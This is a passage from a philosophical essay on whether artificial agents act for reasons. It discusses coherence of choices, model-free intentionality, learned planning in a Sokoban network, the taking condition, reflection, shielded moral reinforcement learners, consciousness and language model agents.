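Butlin and Dung both consider how an agent makes a single choice. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that an agent's choices can undermine one another even if each is well calculated. His example is a guest at a buffet who wants to eat a lot and also wants his friends' respect. If he holds back one moment to protect his reputation and piles up his plate the next, his second choice undermines the aim of his first. To achieve much, he has to weigh the two goals fairly consistently.

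A vacuum could have this problem in an extreme form. Suppose it has one planner for collecting dirt and another for keeping the battery charged, and they take control in alternate minutes. The first sends the vacuum down the corridor towards the kitchen and the second brings it back to the charger, so the kitchen never gets clean even if both planners are flawless.

Those who follow Dennett will not call the vacuum with two planners an agent, because they look for coherence and no set of goals makes good sense of its behaviour. But those who think that agency requires real internal representations often list only representations and calculations as requirements, and the vacuum has all of these. Shea therefore thinks they should add to their list mechanisms that make an agent's choices cohere, and treat the sophistication of these mechanisms as one way in which a system can be more or less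 of an agent. He also argues that these mechanisms matter more as planning becomes more complex, because a system with more goals and more ways of pursuing them can act against its own goals in more ways.

A single reward removes part of the difficulty because it puts dirt and battery charge on one scale. But an agent with both habits and a planner may still set off for the kitchen out of habit, then turn back halfway when the planner takes over and assigns the flour no value. People do something similar when they find themselves driving to their old office.

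Coherence would be too strong a condition on acting for a reason on a particular occasion. The guest who regrets taking a third helping still took it because it was delicious, and Shea accepts that a good deal of incoherence is normal in human beings. But the requirement does bring out a feature of reasons that the devaluation test leaves aside, namely that they can outweigh one another. In the vacuum with two planners, neither the dirt nor the low battery ever outweighs the other, because whichever planner is in control takes only one of them into account.

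### Intentionality without a model

People do many things quickly and automatically, such as braking or greeting a neighbour, and we normally regard these actions as intentional. If acting intentionally required predicting outcomes, it would be doubtful whether many of them were. Davidson denied that someone who acts intentionally must always have deliberated. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) compare model-free agents to the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and planners to his slow, effortful System 2. They conclude that a model-free agent can have intentions, though they warn that psychologists dispute the division into two systems.

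Ashton and Franklin try out a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. A person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes her action might produce it, and acts because of that belief. A reward might stand in for wanting. For belief, they point to the agent's training, which made the action more likely because the action had led to the reward. They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since the agent does not know what its action will lead to.

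Duff's other test is to ask which results would have to be missing for the agent itself to count the action as a failure. Ashton and Franklin suggest that agents with value estimates have something like disappointment, which could be how such an agent registers failure. When the vacuum first reaches the kitchen and receives no reward, its error is 0 − 10 = −10.

However, this number measures missing points rather than missing flour. If the flour were gone but an engineer awarded 10 points anyway, the error would be 0. If the flour were there but the vacuum earned no points, the error would be −10. A person who went to the kitchen to clean up flour would be disappointed in the first case and satisfied in the second. So if the test shows that the vacuum intends anything, it intends to get reward, not to clean up flour. A vacuum with frozen weights need not compute an error at all.

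The comparison with human habit also breaks down because the model-free vacuum has no intention to bring to mind. A commuter may turn left at the usual junction without thinking, but she can say where she is going, and she can stop herself if she has heard that the bridge is closed. Markus Schlosser, the philosopher on whom Ashton and Franklin mainly rely, holds that an intention must guide a habitual action and that the agent must be able to bring it to mind. Ashton and Franklin concede that a model-free agent cannot predict what its actions will change or explain why it chose them, and that it may count as intentional only when considered together with its training environment. But the training environment explains why the vacuum acts as it does, which is not the same as the reason for which it acts. And if Singh is right about Anscombe, an agent can act intentionally for no reason, so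 even a successful defence of model-free intentions would not settle whether such agents act for reasons.

### Networks that learn to plan

The most capable model-free systems can seem to do more than run through habits. In a discussion of the blog post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, one commenter mentions OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play complex video games at a high level. Both are model-free, and both seem to pursue goals. Their stored estimates may just be very good. Or a network trained only by reward, with no model supplied, may have learned to predict and compare outcomes.

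Bush and colleagues looked for such planning in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez and colleagues designed the agent's network in 2019. The network keeps an internal grid that matches the board, and it runs through its three layers three times before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game, but it solved more puzzles when it could wait a few steps before moving, which suggested that it might be planning.

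Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Dung requires less, since he credits any system that has learned instrumental value with a minimal ability to plan. To find the plans, Bush and colleagues trained simple probes on the network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. The probes predicted far better from the network's activity than from the picture of the board alone. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

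The arrows also grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the two ends met. In some puzzles the network first laid out a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps at the start, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved as it waited, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

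To show that the plans cause the moves, the researchers built puzzles with a short solution, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. In 200 puzzles the short and long routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. The researchers then changed the network's activity by adding the pattern that the probe had associated with "never" on squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the whole puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of similar size.

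| Layer changed | Agent goes the long way: probe pattern | Random pattern | Box goes the long way: probe pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between patterns, so the first-layer result for boxes is not very impressive by itself. The third-layer results are hard to explain unless the network was using these states as a plan. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a better route replaced a bad one.

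Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe some of the missing mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They analysed a network of the same design and could read its plans without probes. Each of the network's channels holds one number per square, and many of the channels stand for a direction. A high number on a square means that a box there, or the agent, will move that way. Erasing what 59 of these path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by only 10.5 per cent. Doing it to 37 path channels chosen at random lowered the rate by 41.3 per cent, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels.

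Taufeeque and colleagues also found how the plans grow. The weights that connect the path channels pass activity from one square to the next in the channel's direction, and so encode where a push in that direction will leave a box, which the researchers describe as part of a learned model of the game. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. The network thus checks whether a route is possible. The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to improve it by hand. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after they multiplied the weights that extend plans by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle. They found similar channels and connections in four other networks they had trained separately.

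The term "model-free" is misleading here because it describes only how the designers built and trained the Sokoban agent. The agent now chooses its moves partly by working out where its pushes will lead, which is a form of model-based control. *Agency as a functional kind* requires an agent to model the outcomes of its actions. This definition cannot exclude a system just because its designers gave it no model, since the system may have learned one. DQN might or might not have done so.

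When the Sokoban agent walks round a box to push it from the other side, it also has a state that connects this push with later ones and finally with a target. The model-free vacuum in the hall had no such state. While the agent acts, its network contains the order of means and ends that Anscombe found in the man at the pump, and changing that order changes what the agent does.

It is less clear that the network represents the value of an outcome separately from the outcome. A devaluation test would make one of the targets worthless without changing how it looked. The model-based vacuum has a list where such a change could be recorded. The Sokoban network learned in a world where every target was worth filling, and it builds its plans backwards from anything that looks like a target. Unless it has a further state that represents what a target is worth, it would have to learn from experience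 that this one no longer counted, and until then it would keep making competent plans to fill it. On Dung's definition, it would then lack even goal-directed control.

Later researchers have looked for learned planning in language models. Rhyme is a simple case, since a model that chooses the last word of a line before writing the words that lead up to it has planned ahead, if only by a few words. According to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen reproduced this effect in the Qwen3 family of models. They argue, as the title of their *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) indicates, that it appears as models get larger. Causal evidence may be harder to obtain in language models than in Sokoban. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* also reports that methods that intervene on the main stream of a language model's activity worked for the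 recall of facts but failed for planning, which seems to depend on other parts of the network.

Engineers can also design a system to predict outcomes and evaluate them separately. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) treats it as established that networks can learn to plan through reinforcement, and describes a system called RP1 that learns both a world model and a planner. One part predicts what a sequence of actions would lead to. Another, trained on recorded behaviour, estimates how good the predicted result is for a given goal. A third uses that estimate to revise the sequence, and the cycle repeats before the system acts. Because the goal is an input to the second part, an engineer could replace the goal, and the same predictions would then count in favour of different actions.

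## Treating a consideration as a reason

Butlin would say that a planner such as RP1 acts for reasons. Many other philosophers would disagree, because they think an agent must not only represent a consideration but also treat it as a reason. Some of them think this requires only that the agent take the consideration to favour the action, while others think the agent must be able to doubt whether the consideration is a good reason.

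### The taking condition

Suppose that because of a quirk in a man's brain, the thought of rain always makes his hand close on the nearest umbrella. He believes that it is raining, the rain favours taking an umbrella, and the belief causes him to take one. But he sees no connection between the rain and taking the umbrella, so the rain is not the reason for which he takes it. The taking condition accounts for this, because he does not take the rain to count in favour of anything he does.

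Paul Boghossian made the condition well known as a claim about inference. He held that someone who infers a conclusion must draw it because they take the premises to support it. Others apply the same idea to action. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, builds it into the question by asking whether robots can act in the light of considerations that they take to favour what they do. He calls such considerations agential reasons. A robot's programming and surroundings supply the structuring and triggering causes of what it does, but knowing these causes is not enough to tell us whether it has agential reasons.

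Sandis also thinks that looking inside a machine is the wrong way to understand it. According to the University of Hertfordshire's *Improving the Design of Intelligible Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft*, he compares a system that describes its own programming to a person who explains her actions by describing events in her nerves. On his view, we understand others by sharing behaviour, experiences and practices with them. This fits the way people usually learn one another's reasons, but it gives little help in deciding whether a giant look-up table acts for reasons, since the table might join in our practices perfectly well.

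To meet the taking condition, a machine would need a state that connects the consideration with the action as favouring it, and that state would have to affect what the machine does. The model-based vacuum has no such state. An engineer could make it store, after each calculation, a note that the flour favours crossing, but the note wouldn't meet the condition if nothing in the machine ever used it.

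### Carroll's regress

If taking a consideration to be a reason is itself a judgement, the condition may be impossible to meet. Lewis Carroll described a similar problem in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise then asks why he should accept the conclusion given all three, and he can ask the same question again if Achilles adds a fourth.

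Applied to action, the regress goes like this:

1. An agent acts for a reason only if it takes the reason to favour the action.
2. To take a reason to favour an action is to judge that it does.
3. The agent makes this judgement for a reason.
4. To judge for a reason, the agent must take that reason to support the judgement.
5. This taking is a further judgement, which the agent also makes for a reason, and so on without end.

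People do act for reasons, so one of the steps must be wrong. One could reject the third step and say that the judgement that rain favours an umbrella rests on no further reason. But if the judgement is arbitrary, it is hard to see how it makes the person more rational than the man with the quirk. One could instead reject the second step and say that taking is something less than a judgement, such as following a rule. In discussing the regress, Boghossian suggested that we may have to accept rule-following as a basic notion that nothing simpler explains. This stops the regress, but an engineer couldn't use it to work out what to look for in an artificial agent.

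The regress weakens a common complaint about machines, that they only carry out their programs. Suppose the vacuum's memory contains the rule "if the floor is damp, turn". The rule has no effect until a mechanism applies it. Adding the rule "apply every rule whose condition is met" only creates another rule to apply, so at some point the damp reading must trigger the turn without a further rule. If Carroll's lesson is right, people also have to pass from some considerations to actions without a further judgement. The lack of a further step therefore can't show that the vacuum fails to act for a reason, nor can it show that the vacuum succeeds, since the man with the quirk also acts without one.

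### Stepping back from a motive

Christine Korsgaard requires more than taking a consideration to be a reason. In her view, a self-conscious agent can notice an urge to act, step back from it and ask whether it is really a reason to act. Someone who receives a rude message may want to reply rudely, then wonder whether the sender's rudeness justifies doing so. If she decides that it does, she endorses her motive and acts on it as a reason. If she decides that it doesn't, the urge is just something she has to deal with. Dung cites Korsgaard for the idea that acting for reasons may require representing one's reasons as reasons.

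To treat a consideration as a reason, a machine would have to represent its own inclination as well as the world, hold the inclination back while assessing it, and let the assessment decide what it does. It would also need to assess the inclination by something other than its strength. The projective simulation agent that rejects moves with a bad tag holds an inclination back, but its tags come from the same rewards that formed the inclination.

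A vacuum could come closer by recording how it acquired its preference for crossing the corridor. If it found that all the rewarded runs came from a week when the owner was baking every day, it could discount the preference before making any wasted trips. It would then be assessing its own motive, though it still would not ask whether clean floors were worth caring about. Korsgaard thinks people do ask such questions, and that their answers depend partly on how they value themselves, for instance as someone's friend or a member of a profession.

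She requires only the ability to reflect, so a driver who brakes for a child without reflecting first still acts for a reason. But it is puzzling how an unused ability could help to settle why the driver braked. One answer is that the ability makes a difference even when unused, since the driver would have overridden the movement if braking had seemed wrong. An experimenter could check this in a machine by giving its reflective part information that counts against the action and seeing whether the action stops.

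John McDowell holds that only beings who can weigh reasons as reasons respond to them in the full sense. He grants that when an animal flees danger, the danger is a reason to flee and the animal responds to it. But the animal cannot ask whether the danger is reason enough to flee, whereas a person can, and may stay because the danger is small or because fleeing would leave a friend behind. McDowell connects this ability with concepts and language, and with an upbringing that introduces a child to what he calls, following Wilfrid Sellars, the space of reasons.

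Weighing in this sense requires more than comparing numbers, which even the model-free vacuum does. To meet McDowell's standard, a machine would need a concept of a reason general enough to cover dirt, danger and a promise to its owner, and the ability to judge whether it was giving a consideration the weight that consideration deserved.

The space of reasons also has a social side. *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?* (Heinrichs and Knell, 2021) draws on Sellars and Robert Brandom to analyse the status of artificial agents, and considers the suggestion that recommendation systems are already inside that space. For Brandom, making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can ask you to justify. A system that recommends a film gives people something to reason from, but it is at best a very limited participant unless it can also defend the recommendation or withdraw it when someone shows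 that it was a mistake.

### Animals and young children

These standards seem too high when applied to a toddler. An eighteen-month-old pushes a chair to the kitchen counter and climbs up because there are biscuits on the counter. She cannot reflect on whether the biscuits justify the climb. Yet it seems wrong to say only that the biscuits caused her to climb, because she chose the chair as a way to reach them and would climb down if she found them gone.

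Hans-Johann Glock argues on similar grounds that animals can act for reasons. Like Dancy, he thinks the reasons for which we act are what we know or believe about the world, not mental states. So an animal that can know there is food behind the fence can act in light of that fact. It needs no thoughts about reasons, just as a child can count biscuits before she has any thoughts about numbers.

Susan Hurley reached a similar conclusion but stressed that an animal may act for reasons only in some situations. She discussed an experiment by Sarah Boysen in which a chimpanzee called Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. The dish she pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the remaining dish. She kept pointing to the larger helping and so got the smaller one. But when numerals she had learned replaced the sweets, she pointed to the smaller number and got the larger helping.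 When the real sweets returned, she again pointed to the larger helping. Hurley describes such animals as having islands of practical rationality, where they can act for reasons that they cannot transfer to other situations.

McDowell and Korsgaard can accept these observations, because they deny only that animals respond to reasons as reasons, not that animals act intelligently. So part of the dispute is about which behaviour to call acting for a reason. But the disagreement about the toddler is real, because if the biscuits are the reason for which she climbs, acting for a reason does not require the ability to reflect.

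The toddler's case does not settle the vacuum's. She is hungry, enjoys biscuits, and will want other things tomorrow. Someone might accept that she acts for a reason without reflecting, but think she can do so only because of one of these facts, which are not true of the vacuum. Hurley's islands are more useful for machines, because they show why we should not expect one answer for a whole system. The Sokoban agent can adjust its route when a path is blocked, but may still be unable to adjust when a target no longer counts.

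### Acting by competence

On competence accounts, treating a consideration as a reason takes more than being triggered by it but less than judging that it is a reason. Susanne Mantel holds roughly that someone acts for a normative reason by exercising a competence to register a fact, be moved towards the action it favours, and carry that action out. For example, a good nurse who sees a patient's lips turning blue reaches for the oxygen without needing to judge that blue lips are a reason to give it. Her response is no accident, because training has made her reliable at doing what such facts favour.

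The competence account may explain a case that is difficult for the taking condition. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck acts for a good moral reason, because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being. Yet if asked, Huck would say that all the reasons were on the other side. A defender of the taking condition can say that Huck does take Jim's humanity to count, in how he sees Jim, even though he doesn't conclude that it counts. But then taking is no longer a judgement, and the taking account becomes similar to the competence account.

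A machine with this kind of competence would respond to a fact in the situations where the fact favours the response, and not in others. The vacuum would avoid wet floors when its wheels might slip but not when it had a mop. The CoinRun agent fails this requirement because it runs to the right whether or not that leads to the coin. The requirement is easy to test, but it sets no clear minimum, since a working thermostat is also reliable within its tiny range. Mantel requires the agent to register the fact, which is a higher standard if registering means more than reacting.

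*Can affordances be reasons* takes an enactivist approach to the middle ground. It criticises traditional accounts for idealising agents, and considers whether affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer, can be reasons. This would suit Ernest, which records its situation as interactions. The difficulty is that a chair affords sitting even when there is no reason to sit down.

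### Dung's two conditions

Dung asks what would be enough for an artificial system to be an intentional agent, meaning one that can act for reasons. His first condition is that the system have beliefs. To avoid requiring states exactly like human beliefs, he adopts an account by Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. On this account, the system's information must be sufficiently separate from its motives, and able to combine with other information and with different motives. The information must also have some internal structure, typically with parts that stand for objects and properties. Finally, the system must be sensitive to new information, sort it by subject, and correct its states in light of evidence.

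The vacuum's map does fairly well by this standard, since its entry for the wet kitchen has separate parts for the place and its condition, can serve different aims, and can be corrected. The model-free estimate for crossing fails because it does not separate information from motive. Dung thinks it conceivable that some present or near-future model-based learners could meet the condition.

His second condition is that the system must be able to reflect on its reasons as reasons, and to revise or endorse them as a result. He adds it because a belief can guide behaviour without being a reason for the system. He proposes that the two conditions together are sufficient for a system to own its reasons, but leaves open whether they are necessary, since there may be simpler ways to own them.

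This makes his proposal compatible with Glock's and Hurley's views, but it also means that failing the conditions doesn't show that a system cannot act for reasons. A machine that has beliefs but cannot reflect may still do so, as the toddler seems to. The conditions also concern what a system can do in general. A person who meets both still jerks as she falls asleep, so a machine that met both might also do many things for no reason.

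Dung thinks researchers could look for reflection by using tests of animal metacognition, examining explicit verbal reasoning, or tracking a system's internal representations. The animal tests may be too easy to pass. In a common design, an animal can decline a difficult trial for a small but certain reward, and declining at the right times suggests that it monitors its own uncertainty. But an engineer could get the same behaviour by making a program decline whenever its confidence fell below 70 per cent, without giving it any knowledge of its reasons.

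### Two explanations of one action

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, define an action as autonomous if it can be explained both by a biological or electronic mechanism, as all behaviour can, and reasonably explained as the outcome of deliberation in which the agent puts forward reasons. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the first kind of explanation, while holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both. The reasons do not have to be good, but it must be reasonable to attribute them to the agent, and they must be coherent enough to explain what it did.

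This definition allows the machine to be predictable. Hooker (2018), in an earlier version of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, imagines a household robot whose program its owner understands completely. The robot leaves the dishes unwashed, and when the owner asks why, it answers that its joints are beginning to rust and that a mechanic advised it to stay away from water. Hooker thinks the owner can rationally regard the robot as an agent if they can routinely have such conversations. The robot need not explain every arm movement, because people also do much of their driving and tooth-brushing by habit.

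Hooker and Kim go on to derive ethics from this theory of action:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are necessary conditions for the coherence of reasons.
4. So an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

Hooker and Kim support the third step with Kant's principle that a person's reasons must be consistent with everyone who has the same reasons acting the same way. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient must assume that everyone does, because the validity of a reason should not depend on who has it. But if everyone lied for convenience, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer serve its purpose. They conclude that such reasons contradict themselves and cannot explain the lie.

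Hooker and Kim's conclusion is too strong. Even if the liar is inconsistent, we understand that he lied because it was convenient, and that convenience was his reason for lying. The man at Anscombe's pump, who is poisoning a household, is a standard example of someone acting intentionally, but Hooker and Kim would have to say that he is not acting at all if his plan violates an ethical principle. We can avoid this result and keep their idea that actions have two explanations if we require only that the agent's reasons make sense of the action from the agent's own point of view.

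They are more helpful on how to find a machine's real reason. They treat a machine's instructions as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this", and count the conditions as its reasons. Suppose a designer programs an ambulance to use its siren for non-emergency trips, with a separate rule for each pair of locations and each hour of the day. Every rule looks harmless because it applies so rarely. But the real reason in each case is that the siren saves time, and a general rule of using sirens to save time would fail the ethical test, since drivers would start to ignore them. Finding the real reason therefore requires looking beyond the conditions in each rule to what the whole set of rules has in common.

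This is harder with a trained network, whose only rule may be to use the siren when its output is high enough. Hooker suggests that one could perhaps train a network to "concoct reasons for its output" and then apply ethical tests to those reasons. If the reasons come after the output and cannot change it, they are not the reasons for which the system acted, however coherent they are. This is also the main problem with what language models say about their own reasoning. The robot's explanation that it stopped washing dishes because of rust is better evidence of its reason if it starts again once it has a rustproof coating.

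### A learner that acquires normative reasons

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, designed a reinforcement learner that gets explicit reasons from criticism. Their example is a small grid with a northern and a southern shore, joined by a narrow bridge. The agent starts in the north and has to deliver a package in the south as fast as possible. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent moves onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

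One could give the agent a second reward for behaving morally, but it would then trade one reward against the other. If the agent would lose 4 points for pushing someone off the bridge but gain 5 for the faster delivery, it would push them. Baum and colleagues object that this approach requires assigning numbers to how morally good or bad actions are, and that it makes the decision depend on the agent's estimates of reward.

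They instead add a module that removes actions before the agent chooses. Engineers call such a filter a shield. This one uses a logic of reasons by the philosopher John Horty, in which a reason is a default rule, one that holds unless something overrides it. The example needs two:

- B → wait: if someone is on the bridge, wait.
- D → rescue: if someone is drowning, rescue them.

The agent can also rank its rules. A rule is binding if its condition holds, its conclusion does not contradict those of the other rules the agent is following, and no higher-ranked rule whose condition holds overrides it. The module looks for sets of rules that are binding together and, if there are several, picks one at random. It then leaves the agent only the moves that fit every obligation in that set.

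| Situation | Obligation with no ranking | Obligation with rescue ranked above waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at risk | None | None |
| Someone on the bridge | Wait | Wait |
| Someone drowning | Rescue | Rescue |
| Both, and the agent can do both | Wait and rescue | Wait and rescue |
| Both, and the agent cannot do both | One of the two, at random | Rescue |

In the last row, someone is drowning, and another person on the bridge blocks the way. To start a rescue, the agent would have to step south, which the rule to wait forbids. Suppose the agent has both this rule and the rule to rescue, but no ranking between them, and it happens to pick waiting. The shield then allows it to go left, right or up, to pull someone out, or to stay where it is, and it stays. A "moral judge", which may be a person or a program, now tells the agent that it should have rescued the person in the water because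 that person was drowning.

In response to this feedback, the agent adds the rule D → rescue if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above all the rules it was following when it went wrong. The next time it is in this situation, it sets off to rescue the person. An agent that started with no rules could acquire both rules this way.

### Acting for those reasons or under them

One might say that this agent is merely constrained. The part that learned from rewards still has only the goal of delivering the package, in the thin sense in which a reinforcement learner has goals, and the shield limits how it can do so. Similarly, a driver whose car has a speed limiter is not keeping to the limit for the sake of safety. Sometimes the shield may change nothing, as when someone is on the bridge but the agent would have gone left anyway. The agent would then conform to a reason without acting for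 it, like Kant's shopkeeper, who gives the right change only because it is good for business.

This description fits waiting better than rescuing. When someone is on the bridge, the shield rules out the step south, and rewards settle which of the remaining moves the agent makes. But suppose that someone is drowning near the northern shore while the package is due in the south. The shield leaves only moves that begin a rescue, so the agent begins one even though its rewards favour going south. If the person had not been drowning, the agent would have gone south. The drowning explains the detour, and it does so through a state of the system that links drowning to rescuing.

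The comparison with the speed limiter also wrongly assumes that the shield lies outside the agent. The module that derives obligations is part of the machine, responds to its situation and changes with its experience. An explanation of why the machine went to the drowning person has to include that module, because it derived the obligation to help.

With the module included, the machine has a rule, D → rescue, that serves to represent drowning as favouring a rescue. The model-based vacuum had no such representation. The machine can also let one such consideration override another. There is no regress, because the program applies the rules without needing a further rule for applying them. If taking a consideration to favour an action can be as simple as this, the machine meets the taking condition.

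The machine does not meet Korsgaard's or McDowell's standard for treating a consideration as a reason. It adopts whatever rule the judge gives it after a single complaint. If the judge had said the machine should have stayed where it was because someone was drowning, it would have adopted that rule just as readily, with no way to reject it. A child who is told she should have helped can ask why, and may eventually disagree with the person who told her. The arrow in D → rescue may also mean "favours" only to the people who wrote the rule, and not to the machine.

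Baum and colleagues use a less demanding standard. They call an action justified if it is supported overall by the normative reasons the agent has, and justifiable if it is supported by the normative reasons there actually are. They argue that an agent's actions become justified if it learns good reasons. But an agent can do what its reasons support without doing it for those reasons, as the shopkeeper does, so meeting this standard does not establish that an agent acts for reasons.

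The design also relies on the environment to label the morally relevant facts for the agent, and on the designers to supply the moves that can begin a rescue in each situation. The ranking takes no account of numbers, so rescuing one person would override waiting for three unless someone added a separate label and rule. Two judges who disagreed could leave the agent with each rule ranked above the other. Baum and colleagues leave both inconsistent feedback and the evaluation of the whole approach to future research, so the paper has no results showing how well such an agent would do. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops the same kind of design under the name "reason-based artificial moral agents". It keeps Horty's rules and priorities, and aims to ensure that the agent's behaviour matches the obligations it infers.

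### Does acting for a reason require consciousness?

Some philosophers think that a machine without experiences would have no reasons, even if it could question its judge. Jordan, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Reasoning*, argues that we are conscious of our reasons and acquiesce in them when we act, and that this makes them reasons rather than causes. Kenneth Himma argues that deliberation requires consciousness. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that they are neither autonomous nor responsive to reasons, because they cannot feel.

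Blindsight gives this side some empirical support. Patients with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet when made to guess what is there, they often guess correctly. They do not normally use this information without prompting. A thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area, even though his brain registers it. Plausibly, the glass gives him no reason for which to act until he becomes aware of it.

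However, the patient lacks both visual experience of the glass and the ability to use the information freely in deciding what to do or say. Ned Block calls the first phenomenal consciousness and the second access consciousness. If the patient does not reach because he lacks access consciousness, a machine could have what he is missing without feeling anything. The same applies to the motor predictions that keep a person's elbow clear of the teapot, because they are both unfelt and cut off from the rest of her thinking.

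Jordan's contrast between reasons and causes is also open to question, since Davidson held that reasons are causes. And people seem to act for reasons they aren't consciously thinking about. A cyclist deep in conversation steers round a pothole, and may be unable to recall it a minute later. This suggests that she need not consciously acquiesce in her reason. It doesn't show that an entirely unconscious being could do the same, since she was probably dimly aware of the pothole.

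On the other side, Hooker says that agency requires responsiveness to reasons but does not require feelings. Dung also leaves consciousness out of his account, though he admits that this is controversial. He argues that if agency depended on consciousness, which is notoriously hard to investigate, agency would be equally hard to investigate. He also argues that a separate concept of agency can explain differences between systems that consciousness does not. These are good grounds for studying agency and consciousness separately, but they do not show that a system without experience could act for reasons, which Dung treats as an open question.

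Consciousness may matter more for understanding some reasons than others. It is hard to see what experience would add to the vacuum's grasp of the fact that a floor is wet. But one could argue that an agent that has never felt anything cannot understand why the pain an action would cause counts against doing it. People born unable to feel pain can still avoid an action because it would hurt someone, so having felt pain does not seem necessary. However, these people have felt fear, grief and discomfort, and a machine without experience would have felt nothing comparable.

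## Language model agents and the reasons they state

Unlike the vacuum, which cannot say why it turns away at the kitchen door, a language model agent often writes out its reasons before it acts. It can also change its approach in the middle of a task, although its weights stay fixed. Both abilities make it a more promising candidate for acting for reasons than the vacuum. But it is not obvious that adapting to a text is a kind of learning, or that the agent acts for the reasons it writes down.

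*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) discusses one such agent, the Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built in 2023. A person tells it to perform a Suzuki reaction, a standard way of joining carbon compounds, with the reagents available. The language model writes a line beginning with "GOOGLE", which makes ordinary software search the web for good reaction conditions. The model reads the results and then sends commands to laboratory equipment. It gets the list of available commands only from an introductory text.

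### Learning from the prompt

A model's prompt is the text it is given. The same paper gives the hypothetical example of a model that has never encountered multiplication. If the prompt explains that multiplying A by B means adding up B copies of A, the model can multiply for the rest of the conversation. Its weights have not changed, so it will be unable to multiply in a new conversation without the explanation.

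A language model can also adapt to examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a model plays the defender in the invasion game and its prompt lists the earlier rounds, each with the arrow, the defender's move and the result. If moving right has worked after right arrows, a capable model will probably move right at the next one. If the attacker then begins to point the wrong way, failures accumulate in the list and the model can switch.

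The model seems to meet Dretske's conditions. It has an internal state that correlates with right arrows, and that state comes to produce moves to the right because right arrows have gone with attacks on the right. An experimenter could check this by shuffling the results in the list, much as one could test the vacuum by giving it a faulty sensor. The connection lasts only as long as the list stays in the prompt, but that does not seem to disqualify it. A person with severe amnesia can learn during a visit where the cups are and go to the correct cupboard for that reason, even if she has forgotten by the evening.

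One could object that the model has learned nothing, because frozen weights always turn the same text into the same probabilities and only the input has changed. Räz said something similar about the defender with the switching rule, but the defender's designers wrote that rule. Training produced the language model's rule, although it cannot change while the weights are frozen.

The multiplication example is harder for historical accounts, because the model adopts the method as soon as it is told about it, before it has succeeded or failed with it. People often do the same. Someone who avoids wet tiles because a neighbour warned her about them is acting for a reason, even if she has never slipped. A follower of Dretske could say that she learned long ago that warnings are worth heeding, but would then have to consider whether training a model to follow instructions counts as the same kind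 of learning.

### Text predictors before and after reinforcement

In 2022, Butlin concluded that models trained only to predict text are not agents, partly because their outputs do not affect their inputs during training. Once the model is in use, however, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Choosing words for their effects on later inputs would then be useful, but training did not encourage this. Butlin also considered beam search, in which a translation program compares whole candidate sentences before choosing one. He did not count this as agency, because the program does not choose a sentence for its effect on later inputs.

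That verdict concerned models such as GPT-3. Butlin mentioned that developers had also trained a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, by reinforcement, rewarding responses that people would judge good. It is unclear how his definition applies to this kind of training. If a whole response counts as one output, the model resembles a program playing slot machines, since its response does not affect the next prompt. If each word counts as an output, an early word affects what can follow, and the reward for the finished response can make the model more likely to produce that word because of this effect.

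Training on multi-step tasks removes the doubt. Suppose a model must repair a faulty program and earns a reward only when all the tests pass. Opening the right file earns no reward itself, but it makes the repair possible. If training strengthens the sequences of commands that succeed, the model becomes more likely to open the file because of what opening it led to, just as the vacuum became more likely to cross the corridor. By Butlin's criteria, a model trained this way is an agent, and it remains one after its developers freeze the weights.

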